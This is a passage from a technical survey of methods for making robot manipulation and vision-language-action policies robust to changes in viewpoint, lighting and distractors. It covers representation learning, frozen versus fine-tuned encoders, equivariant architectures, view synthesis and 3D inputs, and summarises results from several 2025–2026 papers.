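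Changing the viewpoint moved the variant part of the representation 14 times as much as the invariant part in the pushing task and 8.4 times as much in the picking task. Giving the policy both parts instead of only the invariant part made little difference to success, so the benefit doesn't depend on hiding the camera angle from the policy. The policy could apparently learn to rely on the invariant part.

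### A compact summary that predicts the future

Feng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Copper-Policy*, found a similar separation without training for it explicitly. Their policy compresses the output of a frozen video encoder into a few dozen vectors, 28 of them on LIBERO, which they call the World representation. The network that does the compressing also receives the instruction. In outline, the loss is:

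‖v_a − u_a‖² + ‖v_z − u_z‖²

As in π0.5, the network predicts velocities that turn noise into an output. The first term is the velocity error for the coming actions, and the second is the error for the World representation of coming images. A slowly updated copy of the compressing network supplies the targets for the second term, which helps prevent the representation from collapsing to a constant. The method assumes that the information that helps predict how an instructed task will unfold is also the information that matters for control. Fine spatial detail reaches the action head through a separate set of features from the current image.

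The table shows, in percent, what each part contributes. RoboTwin is a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, and its column averages results from familiar and randomised scenes. The real-robot column covers folding a towel, placing a banana and stacking bowls, with half credit for partial success.

| Version | *LIBERO-Plus* | RoboTwin | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy | 80.9 | 41.9 | 96.3 |
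| Without predicting the future | 79.1 | 28.8 | 43.3 |
| Without the World representation | 74.6 | 32.7 | 84.7 |
| Without current-image features | 74.1 | 39.0 | 20.7 |

On *LIBERO-Plus*, predicting the future raised overall success by less than two percentage points, and its effect varied by type of change. Success rose from 53.9% to 67.3% with reworded instructions and from 76.2% to 78.7% with moved cameras, but fell from 78.6% to 73.7% with new starting postures and from 90.3% to 84.2% with new backgrounds. On the real robot, prediction raised success at towel folding from 4% to 93%, while bowl stacking was at 100% with or without it. On both RoboTwin and the real robot, using a World representation trained without prediction was worse than using no World representation.

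Copper-Policy's success rate on RoboTwin fell from 70.8% in familiar scenes to 13.0% when the layout, distractors, background and lighting were randomised together. π0.5 scored 70.7% in the familiar scenes and 46.0% in the randomised ones. However, π0.5 was pretrained on large amounts of robot data and Copper-Policy was not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the representation.

Feng and colleagues altered 1,600 images in five ways, including noise, blur and a small camera shift. A linear probe could still identify the alteration from the World representation with 99.8% accuracy, so the features were far from invariant. However, the directions in which alterations moved the features overlapped less with the directions in which the features moved as the task progressed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.80 without future prediction and 0.19 with it, compared with 0.02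 for random directions. This separation may make the alterations less harmful, but the measurement doesn't show that this is why the policy succeeds.

### Responding the same way in similar states

*Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to the policy itself. The penalty is based on the idea that if moving a banana on the table doesn't change the right action in one state, it shouldn't in similar states either. Older penalties make a policy less sensitive to everything, including the position of its target.

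Their method, InneR, starts from the Jacobian J, a matrix of how much each action changes when each input changes slightly. It groups each state with others where the policy responds to similar inputs, averages JᵀJ over the group and computes the eigenvalues e₁ ≥ … ≥ eₙ of the average. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the policy responds to one direction of change in the input. For n inputs and m actions, the penalty is:

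(eₘ₊₁ + … + eₙ) / (e₁ + … + eₙ)

With m actions, a policy can respond to at most m independent directions in any one state. If it responds to the same m directions throughout the group, the penalty is 0.

Suppose a policy outputs one action from two inputs, the positions of the cup and the banana, and J is the action's sensitivity to each. In one state J is (1, 0.1), and in a similar state it is (1, −0.1), so the policy reacts to the banana in opposite directions. The average of JᵀJ over the two states has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and the penalty is about 0.01. Removing the reaction to the banana reduces the penalty to 0. But the penalty would also be 0 if J were (1, 0.1) in both states. The method therefore discourages reactions to irrelevant objects only when they vary between similar states.

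A drone-landing simulation tested InneR by giving policies both the true landing point and a false one. The points' horizontal coordinates had a correlation of 0.9 during training but were unrelated in the test. A simple network trained on 500 demonstrations landed successfully in 88.4% of test runs with InneR and 77.0% without it. For a diffusion policy trained on 100 demonstrations, the figures were 76.6% and 59.4%. Penalties that reduce overall sensitivity did worse than plain behaviour cloning. Because the two points did not always match in training, the demonstrations contained evidence of which one to follow. A false point that always matched the true one would be a harder test.

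Christie and colleagues trained diffusion policies to close a coffee maker, stack cubes and push a pot with a real robot arm, and ran 20 trials per task and condition. When the input included the positions of three pieces of fruit, the policies succeeded in an average of 56.7% of trials with InneR and 18.3% without it. When the input left out the fruit, the averages were 75.0% with InneR and 73.3% without it. An engineer who knew that the fruit was irrelevant could therefore have done better by leaving it out of the input than by keeping it in and using InneR.

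InneR also has practical limits. It made training five to six and a half times slower in a test with 16 inputs, and the slowdown grows with the number of inputs. All the experiments used measured positions instead of images. In the drone task with three distractor drones, the diffusion policy landed in 80.9% of runs with InneR and 82.2% without it. On the coffee maker, the policy trained with InneR succeeded in 40% of trials with 1.5 mm of noise added to the object positions, compared with 10% for plain cloning, but it failed with 2 mm.

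### What one task can ignore, another may need

The choice of alterations, rewards, contexts or matched pairs before training determines what the policy learns to ignore. Hua and colleagues point out that a change of camera is irrelevant for recognising an object but essential for estimating the viewpoint. A robot reaching for an object also needs the viewpoint, so its reach would be less accurate if its features discarded the viewpoint before the network had used it. Matching the final actions avoids this problem because the network can still use the camera's position to compute them.

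Relevance can also change during a task. When a robot stacks one block on another, the lower block's position doesn't matter until the arm has grasped the upper one. Christie and colleagues tested a version of InneR that treats the same directions as irrelevant in every state. In the drone test with the misleading cue, this version lowered the simple network's success rate to 34.3%, far below that of plain cloning, though it still helped the diffusion policy.

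The problem is greater for a VLA, which has to follow many instructions with one network. The colour of the cup is irrelevant to "pick up the cup" but matters for "pick up the red cup", so no fixed invariance to colour suits both. Copper-Policy's World representation can adjust because the instruction helps determine what it keeps. Yet the policy's lowest score on *LIBERO-Plus*, 67.3%, came when the instruction was reworded. Feng and colleagues note that the policy relies on a frozen text encoder and had no pretraining that links language to images.

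## Do pretrained visual features make a policy robust?

The methods in the previous section need someone to choose the image edits, rewards or matched pairs that teach a policy what to ignore. A pretrained encoder might make much of that work unnecessary. DINOv2, for example, was trained on 142 million unlabelled images, which presumably include cups on many kinds of tables and in varied light. If its features for a cup hardly change when the tablecloth turns from white to green, an action head trained only with the white cloth should still work with the green one.

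Pretraining doesn't guarantee a robust policy, because a general-purpose encoder also represents details that are irrelevant to the task, such as the color of a tablecloth. Engineers must decide whether to freeze the encoder, so that training changes only the later layers, or fine-tune it on the robot data. Freezing keeps everything the encoder learned, but its features may lack details that a grasp requires. Fine-tuning can add those details, but if every demonstration uses a white tablecloth, it can also ruin the features for a green one without affecting the training loss.

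### Early tests of frozen encoders

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, trained 240 encoders and 11,520 RL policies for a robot finger that reaches for a cube or pushes it. Each encoder learned to compress simulated images of the set-up into ten numbers and was then frozen while the policies trained. The encoders' images included cubes of eight colours, but the policies trained with only four of them. This let the researchers test the policies on colours that were new only to the policy and on colours that were also new to the encoder.

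Policies that earned more reward in training also did better with colours that were new to the policy but not to the encoder. When the colours were new to both, training reward no longer predicted success, but a test that needs little compute did. The researchers trained a small network to predict facts such as the cube's position from the encoder's features, then measured its error on images with a similar shift. They used this test to select 50 policies for a real robot. About 80% of these policies brought the finger within 5 cm of a green or blue cube, although they had trained only in simulation.

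Adding noise to the encoder's training images also made the policies more robust. Keeping colour, position and other factors in separate features made no difference after controlling for how much information the features contained. All these encoders were trained on images of the same robot, so the results may not carry over to encoders trained on internet photographs.

*What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (Burns, Witzel and colleagues, 2023) compared 15 frozen encoders on ten simulated tasks, changing the lighting, the textures and the number of distracting objects. Four were designed for robots, and most of those had been trained on videos of people handling objects. These four did well in familiar conditions, but when the conditions changed, the best of them ranked only seventh and one fell from 39.9% success to 6.6%.

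Among vision transformers, the best predictor of robustness was how well the encoder's attention outlined objects, which it had not been trained to do. The Jaccard index measures this by dividing the area shared by the attention map and the object by the total area they cover together. If each covers 60 pixels and they share 40, the index is 40/80 = 0.5. Accuracy at classifying photographs was a poor predictor. On a real robot with new lighting and a moved screwdriver, a policy using an encoder with a high index picked up the screwdriver in 40% of runs, while one using an encoder designed for control never did. This is weak support for the index because the test compared only two encoders, with ten runs each.

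### Later comparisons

*Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an encoder's segmentation performance predicts policy success. It compared nine encoders in four simulated settings, and none was best in all four. The correlation between segmentation performance and policy success averaged −0.04, although it reached 0.53 in RoboCasa, where the robot has to locate objects precisely. The accuracy of a probe that read the full state of the scene, including object positions, materials and the robot's joints, had an average correlation of 0.75 with policy success.

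These results don't directly overturn the earlier finding. Dong and colleagues measured trained segmentation instead of the outlines in attention maps, and they included other types of network. They also mostly measured success without deliberately changing the conditions, so an encoder could rank low in their tests and still lose little performance when the lighting changes.

*Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026) tested frozen encoders under deliberate shifts. The table gives average success rates in percent under new textures, distractors and, in the simulated benchmark MetaWorld only, new lighting. The last two encoders in the table learned partly or wholly from first-person videos of people.

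| Frozen encoder | MetaWorld | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 39 | 7 |
| Theia | 47 | 7 |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 12 |
| VC-1 | 10 | 3 |
| R3M | 0 | 0 |

On the real arm, the ResNet policy did about as well in familiar conditions as the study's best policy, which succeeded in 56% of runs. Its success rate collapsed under the shifts, even though its encoder was pretrained on varied photographs. Policies whose encoders group features by object did better under the shifts, succeeding in 28% and 41% of runs.

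The low scores of VC-1 and R3M are not clear evidence that pretraining for robots fails to bring robustness, because those two encoders gave the policy a single vector for the whole image, while the other three gave it a grid of 49 or 196 vectors. When *HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) averaged DINOv2's grid into one vector per camera view and retrained the policy, success fell from 32.3% to 9.9%. When every encoder kept its grid, VC-1 ranked seventh of 20 on one set of tasks and sixteenth on another.

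Newer work also suggests that the kind of robot pretraining matters. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) introduces CAIP, an encoder that learns to match images with actions. Every encoder tested got worse with brighter light, dimmer light or two distractors, but CAIP remained the strongest, roughly 20–30% ahead of the vision encoder from Qwen3.5. *DynaFLIP* (2026) reports a similar advantage from adding a frozen encoder, trained on how scenes change, to π0.5. Both comparisons come from the developers of the winning encoder.

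### What fine-tuning does to a VLA's features

A VLA starts from a vision-language model that can name thousands of objects. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of this knowledge remains after training on robot actions. It compares OpenVLA with Prismatic, the vision-language model OpenVLA was built on, and with other models such as Qwen2.5-VL.

In the first test, Prismatic, Qwen2.5-VL and OpenVLA received photographs of cups, bottles and knives, each with a question asking whether the object was there. Features were extracted at the object's name. In two-dimensional t-SNE plots of these features, the three classes formed separate clusters for Prismatic and Qwen2.5-VL but overlapped for OpenVLA. The plots are only qualitative evidence, because classes that overlap in two dimensions can still be separable in the full feature space.

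Similarly, attention maps from the middle layers showed Qwen2.5-VL's attention concentrated on the object in the question and OpenVLA's scattered over the background and other objects. But OpenVLA wasn't built from Qwen2.5-VL, so training on actions may not explain all of the difference.

To measure lost knowledge more directly, Kachaev and colleagues built VL-Think, a set of eight simulated tasks. A carrot lies where the robot can grasp it reliably, and several boards show different pictures. The instruction names one picture, such as a star, a weather icon or an odd number, and the robot must put the carrot on the matching board. The vision-language models instead answer whether that board is present and whether it is on the left, in the centre or on the right. The table gives success rates in percent.

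| Picture on the board | Prismatic | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69 | 69 | 82 |
| Shape | 59 | 40 | 48 |
| Public sign | 62 | 24 | 30 |
| Weather icon | 62 | 32 | 27 |
| Traffic sign | 48 | 29 | 28 |
| Arrow | 47 | 26 | 24 |
| Laundry symbol | 37 | 30 | 29 |
| Odd or even number | 45 | 43 | 42 |

OpenVLA kept its knowledge of colours, which robot instructions often mention, but did much worse on most symbols. If there are three boards, as the answer options suggest, its scores on signs, icons and arrows are no better than chance. Prismatic only has to answer a question, while OpenVLA has to move, so some of what looks like lost knowledge could be failed movement. But OpenVLA scored 69% on colours, so clumsy movement probably doesn't explain its scores below 35%. The knowledge may still be in its features but go unused when it chooses an action.

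### Keeping features close to a teacher

The last column of the table is for a model that Kachaev and colleagues trained with an extra loss. A frozen vision model, the teacher, processes the same images as the policy, and training rewards the policy for features that resemble the teacher's:

total loss = action loss − λ · (1/k) Σ cos(P(hⱼ), zⱼ)

Here hⱼ is the policy's feature vector for patch j of the image, taken from a middle layer, and zⱼ is the teacher's vector for the same patch. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. P is a small network that converts hⱼ, which has 4,096 numbers, into a vector of 768 numbers, the same length as zⱼ. P stays fixed because a trainable P could learn to match the teacher's vectors without the policy's features changing. A weight λ of 0.2 worked best.

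The researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA on 1,400 simulated demonstrations and tested it under 13 kinds of shift, with 128 random seeds. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, for each of three groups.

| What changed | Standard fine-tuning | With alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, instructions, distractors | 53.4 | 60.6 |
| Textures and image noise | 66.0 | 72.4 |
| Positions and starting poses | 33.3 | 38.7 |

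The paper reports a relative gain of up to 10%, but these averages imply gains of about 13%, 10% and 16%. Success improved except when an object moved during the task, where it fell from 23% to 20%.

The gain depends heavily on the teacher, whether P is trainable, and which layer is aligned. With SigLIP as the teacher instead of C-RADIOv3, or with a trainable P, success in the first group was 54%, almost the same as without alignment. Aligning an early layer lowered it to 51%. These comparisons use the same groups of tests as the main result, so choosing the best settings may have inflated the gain. All the tests were in simulation. Anchor-Align, which also anchors the model's representation, didn't stand out from other policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*.

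It's also unclear whether the method works by restoring lost knowledge. Fine-tuning lowered the average score over VL-Think's eight tasks by 17 points, and alignment recovered only about two of them, although it improved the scores for colours, shapes and public signs. A linear classifier on the features classified photographs with 79.9% accuracy before fine-tuning, 77.5% after standard fine-tuning and 82.1% with alignment. By this measure, fine-tuning did only mild damage, and alignment added information that the pretrained OpenVLA didn't have.

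### Freezing part of the model

Freezing is the simplest way to protect pretrained features, but its effect varies widely. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) froze parts of a vision-language model while training it on a large amount of robot data. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) froze DINOv2 in a small policy. The table gives success rates in percent, and its last row averages the 13 shifts from *Don't Blind Your VLA*.

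| Source | Frozen part | Test | Nothing frozen | Part frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Data Scaling* | Vision encoder | *LIBERO-Plus* | 78.9 | 81.3 |
| *Beyond Data Scaling* | Vision encoder and lower half of the language model | *LIBERO-Plus* | 78.9 | 82.6 |
| *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* | Vision encoder | LIBERO | 97.0 | 77.2 |
| Kachaev and colleagues | Vision encoder | 13 shifts | 53.6 | 2.5 |

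In the last result, the policy succeeded in at most 5% of runs under every shift, including mild ones. It had probably not learned the task, so the result doesn't show that frozen features are fragile.

The differences may arise because a frozen encoder works only if the layers after it can learn to use its features. The results in *MAPS* (2025) fit this explanation. Freezing the vision encoders generally helped, while freezing the language model reduced success to nearly zero on SimplerEnv, a simulator modelled on real robot set-ups. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern after turning various vision-language models into policies with the same small action head. Good control depended much more on fine-tuning the vision encoder than on fine-tuning the language part. Training the vision encoder on actions first also helped, even if it then stayed frozen, which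 suggests that ordinary pretraining leaves out visual information that robots need.

### Web data and blocked gradients

Co-training can also help preserve a model's pretrained knowledge. Each batch mixes robot demonstrations with captioned images and questions about pictures, so losing that knowledge raises the loss. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence combined co-training with a second protection in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). They argue that much of the damage to pretrained knowledge in models like π0 comes from the action head, which starts with random weights.

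Early in training, the changes to the pretrained features depend on the head's random initial weights. Suppose the head computes an action a = w · z from a feature z = 2, and the right action is 1. If w starts at 0.3, the action is 0.6, which is too low, so training raises z. If w starts at −0.3, the action is −0.6, which is also too low, but training lowers z because w is negative.

Knowledge insulation blocks this correction. The action head still takes z as input, but its training treats z as a constant and adjusts only w. That alone would teach the pretrained model nothing about control, so the method also trains it to predict the same actions as tokens, as π0-FAST does. The tokens only train the features, and the faster action head controls the robot.

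On real-robot tasks from DROID, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45, each ±0.09, so the differences could be due to chance. But π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance at clearing a table, although each of the insulated model's steps took about 20% more computation. Freezing the whole pretrained model instead of insulating it gave 0% success.

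Blocking the gradients also made the robot follow instructions more reliably, though co-training without blocking could do this too. Web data was particularly important for instructions about objects absent from the robot data. The model still ignored some instructions, probably because of correlations in the training data. Driess and colleagues tested new rooms and objects but didn't measure the effects of light, background or camera position separately, so their results are mainly evidence about language and object knowledge.

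Methods that protect pretrained features during large-scale training may not work when a team later adapts the model to a few tasks. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) reimplemented co-training with knowledge insulation for finetuning, using one web example for every three robot examples. The resulting policy did worse than plain behaviour cloning on *LIBERO-PRO* and *LIBERO-Plus*. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) combined co-training with actions written as text and reached 78.17% on SimplerEnv. Adding a second vision encoder, so that one stayed frozen while the other was trained, raised this only to 78.46%, although the paper reports clearer benefits under visual and language changes.

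### Better features, worse controllers

All these protections assume that features that are better by some general measure will also produce better robot policies. HIVE-Bench tested this by pairing each of 20 encoders with the same action head on 24 simulated two-handed tasks. DINOv3 was better than DINOv2 of the same size at segmenting images and matching points between them, but its policies' success rates were 1 to 9 percentage points lower on RoboCasa and 19 to 22 lower on RoboTwin. An encoder's accuracy at classifying photographs had a rank correlation with policy success of only 0.07 on RoboCasa and 0.38 on RoboTwin.

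The most informative measure was a probe's accuracy at predicting the robot's commanded motion from two images. On RoboTwin, the probe's error had a correlation of −0.75 with success. Training policies for only the five encoders with the lowest error would have found one within half a point of the best. On RoboCasa, choosing five encoders this way did worse than picking five at random.

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned five encoders on RoboTwin. Success rose for all five, by 2 to 26 points, even though a probe for object positions became less accurate for four of them. Features that lose information are therefore not necessarily damaged, since the loss is harmless if the task doesn't require that information. For example, a robot that only picks up cups doesn't need to recognize laundry symbols.

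Menlo's *Why Didn't a Better Encoder Produce a Better Robot Policy?* describes a more extreme case from a robotics project. The team improved its encoder until its compressed features matched raw image patches on probing tests. The policy succeeded in about 90% of runs with ordinary vision, 85% with an earlier version of the encoder, and 54% with a more sophisticated version that also used the robot's joint readings. When the compressed features replaced ordinary vision, it never succeeded. A reply to the post suggests that the drop to 54% may reflect poor tuning, because the new features had different statistics and the action head may have needed different training settings. Training a probe to predict the expert's actions from the features would help settle this.

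### When pretraining helps

Pretrained features are most useful when robot data is scarce. In Mallak and Maalouf's driving tests, policies learned from a handful of recorded drives, and those with frozen pretrained features did by far the best in unfamiliar conditions. Menlo's review of earlier work found that nearly all reported gains from frozen encoders came with 10 to 100 demonstrations. With more data, a policy can learn adequate features itself, and the details a frozen encoder leaves out hurt performance more.

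Pretraining can still provide a better starting point for fine-tuning. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* compared policies on LIBERO under familiar conditions. The policy that fine-tuned DINOv2 succeeded in 97.0% of runs. Training the encoder from random weights gave 78.1%, about the same as keeping DINOv2 frozen.

Whether stable features are enough also depends on the kind of shift. They are enough when the tablecloth changes, but when the camera moves, the action head must also interpret positions in the image differently, and training from a single viewpoint doesn't prepare it for that. In Hua and colleagues' pushing task, a frozen pretrained encoder recovered less than half of the success lost when the camera turned.

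No encoder is best for every change of appearance. *Ego Guidance* compared features from different encoders as prediction targets. SigLIP2 features gave the highest average on *LIBERO-Plus*, but DINOv2 features worked best for image noise and changed layouts, and features from Qwen's vision encoder worked best for new lighting and backgrounds.

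## Can the architecture build in the right invariances?

Cross-view consistency training used matched pairs of images to teach a policy to act from a new camera position. Engineers can also build the relation between camera and robot into the network as a fixed calculation.

An invariance built into the architecture holds for every input that fits its assumptions, even one unlike any demonstration, whereas a learned invariance is reliable only near the training examples. Convolutional layers, for instance, apply the same weights everywhere in an image, so when a cup shifts, its features shift with it and otherwise stay the same. But training can't correct a built-in assumption that is wrong for the task.

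### When the scene turns, the action turns

Suppose a cup stands 20 cm to the right of the gripper, and someone turns the table by 90° so that the cup is 20 cm ahead. The gripper should open as wide as before, so the width of the grip should be invariant. But the direction of the reach should turn by 90° too, and this property is called equivariance. In simplified notation, *EquiVLA* (2026) defines it as:

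f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here g is a rotation, x is the scene and f is the policy. Rotating the scene and then choosing an action gives the same result as choosing an action for the original scene and then rotating that action.

To see what this adds, take a policy that receives the cup's position, x cm to the right and y cm ahead, and outputs a movement:

right = w₁x + w₂y

ahead = w₃x + w₄y

In the only demonstration, the cup is at (20, 0) and the expert moves 10 cm to the right. This sets w₁ to 0.5 and w₃ to 0. The demonstration doesn't determine w₂ or w₄, because they multiply y, which is 0. If those weights start at zero, training leaves them there, and the arm doesn't move when the cup is at (0, 20). Equivariance to 90° turns forces w₄ = w₁ and w₃ = −w₂, so the same demonstration determines all four weights, and the arm correctly moves 10 cm ahead.

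*EquiVLA* applies this idea to GR00T N1.5, a VLA with a frozen vision-language model. It rotates the scene camera's image in steps of 45°, runs the encoder on all eight versions, rotates the features back and averages them. If the table turns by 45°, the encoder receives nearly the same eight images in a different order, so the average turns with the table. This is only approximate, because after a 45° rotation the patches of a square image don't line up with the original grid. In the action head, the weights in every layer are constrained like the four weights above, which makes the head exactly equivariant.

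On LIBERO, the new action head raised average success from 78.1% to 91.0%, and the averaged visual features raised it to 92.6%. These tests used LIBERO's standard scenes, so the gains are evidence of easier learning more than of robustness. On a real robot with 20 trials per task, successes rose from 13 to 19 for placing a letter block that lay at a random angle, and from 3 to 10 for stacking a triangular block. They stayed at 17 for folding shorts, which hardly depends on orientation.

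In *EquiVLA*'s results, the built-in symmetry helped more when there were more demonstrations. The lead over the ordinary model was 1.8 points with 10% of the demonstrations, 10.6 with 40% and 14.5 with all of them. The paper nevertheless describes the symmetry as most useful when demonstrations are scarce.

The method also increases the time per step from 64 to 194 milliseconds, and its constrained action head can't reuse pretrained weights. Turning the image is equivalent to turning the table only if the camera looks straight down, and the method doesn't cover tilting. *Efficient Hybrid SE(3)-Equivariant Visuomotor Flow Policy via Spherical Harmonics for Robot Manipulation* (2026) builds in rotations in all three dimensions, and its policy did best among those tested when the researchers tilted the table and the objects.

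### Redrawing the image

If a camera has moved since training, one remedy is to correct its images before they reach the policy. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) does this with a view-synthesis model, a network that takes images from known camera positions and generates the view from another position. The model converts the current images to the training cameras' viewpoints at about 30 frames per second. The policy stays frozen and needs no new demonstrations, whereas Feature Linear Adaptation needs one demonstration per task.

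The table gives average success rates in percent on LIBERO with the scene camera moved by three amounts. The largest moves reach 15 cm and 60°.

| Policy | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.4 | 72.2 | 45.0 |
| π0.5, fine-tuned on many viewpoints | 87.6 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
| π0.5 with redrawn images | 96.4 | 94.8 | 92.5 |

Heo and colleagues call the method zero-shot. That is true of the policy, but for these tests they fine-tuned the view-synthesis model on 491 simulated scenes, each seen from 64 viewpoints. The scenes had LIBERO's robot and workspace layout but different objects and textures. Fine-tuning raised success on the long tasks from 33.2% to 88.6%. π0.5 with no correction reached 49.0%, so correcting the view without fine-tuning was worse than not correcting it. Projecting the image using the simulator's exact depth measurements gave 81.1%, so correct geometry alone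 recovers most of the loss. The remaining gap may come from visible flaws in the projected images.

Heo and colleagues tested the original view-synthesis model on a real robot without fine-tuning it. They replaced one of the robot's two cameras with a camera in a new place and ran each of four tasks ten times. They report success rates comparable to those from the training viewpoint.

The method requires the positions of both the old and the new camera. For hand-held cameras, the researchers got these from printed markers on the table. If someone bumps a fixed camera and nobody measures its new position, the software will redraw the image incorrectly. The redrawn view can also be poor if the only camera is far from the training position, because parts of the scene are hidden from it.

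### Predicting the action in the camera's frame

CamVLA, which Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, introduce, estimates the camera's orientation instead of requiring it. An ordinary policy outputs a movement in the robot's coordinates, so it has to learn how the camera's directions relate to the robot's. CamVLA outputs the movement as it would appear from the camera, Δp_c, and separately predicts the rotation R between camera and robot. A fixed formula combines them:

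Δp_b = R · Δp_c

If the cup is 10 cm to the right from the camera's point of view, and the camera's axes are turned 30° from the robot's, the robot should move 8.7 cm along its first axis and 5 cm along its second. If the camera turns further, Δp_c may change, but the formula that converts it stays the same.

CamVLA predicts a change in position, so the camera's own position cancels out of the formula when one position is subtracted from another. In the real-robot tests, the average error in the predicted camera position reached 27 cm after a 15° move, but this had no direct effect on the motion. The error in the predicted rotation was 9.4°, which would put the end of a 10 cm movement about 1.6 cm off. The policy can correct some of that error using later images.

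In simulation, the training cameras were placed at 15° intervals around the robot, with the test cameras between them. The table gives π0's success rates (%) for different spacings of the training cameras. The last column gives the results with the true rotation instead of the predicted one.

| Spacing | π0 | π0 with CamVLA | CamVLA, true rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 33.2 | 51.4 | 52.3 |
| 30° | 25.5 | 34.0 | 40.0 |
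| 45° | 16.8 | 21.2 | 26.3 |

Even with the true rotation, success halves as the training views get sparser. Li, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to changes in the visual features. The formula handles the geometry, but the network still has to recognise the cup and choose Δp_c from an unfamiliar view. With 15° spacing, every test camera was only 5° from a training camera, so the 51.4% doesn't show what happens after large camera moves.

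On a real arm, CamVLA raised π0's success rate from 16.0% to 29.3% after a 15° camera move, and from 63.3% to 79.0% with no move. The improvement was between 13 and 16 points at every angle tested, so much of it seems to be a general benefit rather than added robustness. CamVLA needs only a single colour image when running, but training it requires demonstrations filmed by several cameras whose positions are known. The tests excluded the wrist camera, so they don't cover a shift in that view.

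### Encoders trained on geometry

*GeoAware-VLA* (Abouzeid, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) replaces the policy's image encoder with VGGT, a network trained to infer camera positions, depth and 3D points from photographs. VGGT stays frozen, and a small trainable layer converts its features for the policy. The method needs no depth sensors or camera calibration, but it requires retraining the policy with the new encoder.

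Success from unseen viewpoints on LIBERO rose from 37.9% to 82.6% for one policy and from 41.4% to 77.9% for another, with no loss from the original viewpoint. Success depends heavily on which layers supply the features. On the long tasks, the success rate from unseen viewpoints was 72.7% with features from four layers spread through VGGT and 34.3% with features from its last four layers.

Abouzeid and colleagues attribute the gain to features that change less with viewpoint. Features of the same scene from two viewpoints had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with VGGT and 0.77 with the original encoder. But a third policy, Evo-0, which uses VGGT alongside an ordinary encoder, had a similarity of only 0.69 and still succeeded in 66.6% of runs from unseen viewpoints, far more than the original policy, so similar features can't be the whole explanation. The geometric information in the features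 may matter more than whether they stay the same.

The robustness also depends on which camera moves. When Heo and colleagues tested GeoAware-VLA on the long tasks, it succeeded in 82.9% of runs with the scene camera moved and in 5.2% with the wrist camera moved. They suggest the policy had learned to interpret the geometry relative to the wrist camera. π0.5 with redrawn images succeeded in 88.6% of runs in both cases.

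### 3D inputs

A depth camera measures how far away each visible point is. Software can use the camera's position to convert these measurements into the robot's coordinates. Suppose the camera is 20 cm from the robot's base along one axis and the cup is 30 cm beyond the camera. The software places the cup at 20 + 30 = 50 cm. If the camera moves 10 cm towards the cup, the sum becomes 30 + 20, which is still 50 cm. If nobody updates the camera's recorded position, the software adds 20 + 20 and places the cup at 40 cm.

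In principle, then, any policy with 3D input should tolerate a moved camera. In *Adapt3R*, Wilcox, Ghanem and colleagues (2025) found that two existing 3D policies didn't. On a real robot, one of them, 3D Diffuser Actor, lost 55.6% of its performance from a new viewpoint, compared with 44.4% for a policy that used ordinary images. The coordinates of each point stay correct when the camera moves, but the camera sees different surfaces and records more points on some objects than on others. The researchers suspect these policies relied on the overall shape of the point cloud.

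Adapt3R uses 3D information only to locate things. A pretrained image encoder computes features for each part of the image, and Adapt3R attaches them to the corresponding 3D points. It then expresses the points relative to the gripper, discards those outside the workspace and combines the rest into a single vector. In the real-world test, Adapt3R's success rate fell by less than 6% from the new viewpoint. In simulation, success fell from 91.9% to 82.9% when the scene camera moved about 115° around the workspace. Without the image features, success fell from 60.9% to 4.4%.

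Wilcox and colleagues say the main limitation is the reliance on depth and calibration. Many large robot datasets have missing or incorrect depth and calibration data, and depth cameras fail on shiny or translucent objects, including many drinking glasses.

The four methods place different demands on the engineer:

| Method | Required in use | Required beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| AnyCamVLA | Positions of the old and new cameras | A view-synthesis model suited to the images |
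| CamVLA | One colour image | Retraining with several calibrated cameras |
| GeoAware-VLA | Colour images | Retraining with a geometric encoder |
| Adapt3R | Depth and calibration | Retraining with depth and calibration |

### Robots on a moving base

A robot's readings of its own position can mislead a policy even when the images look familiar. Suppose an arm slides up and down a rail, and has to rise from 100 cm to 120 cm at one shelf and from 160 cm to 180 cm at another. The task is the same, but if positions are given as absolute heights, both the input and the correct output differ by 60 cm. If the policy trained only at the lower shelf, a reading of 160 cm is outside its training data, and the policy may output a target near 120 cm, which sends the arm down into the shelf below.

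Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, compared three ways to encode the rail positions of a robot that picks up fallen bottles in a mock convenience store. The simplest uses absolute readings for both the state s and the target position a. The episode-relative encoding subtracts the position at the start of the run, s₀:

s′ₜ = sₜ − s₀

a′ₜ = aₜ − s₀

In the example, the start is then 0 and the target is 20 for both shelves. The chunk-relative encoding gives the policy no rail position and measures each chunk of actions from the position where the chunk begins.

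All three policies trained on the same 2,500 demonstrations. The unfamiliar conditions combined new shelf positions with new types of bottle. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot left the bottle standing on the shelf.

| Encoding | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 5 | 0 |
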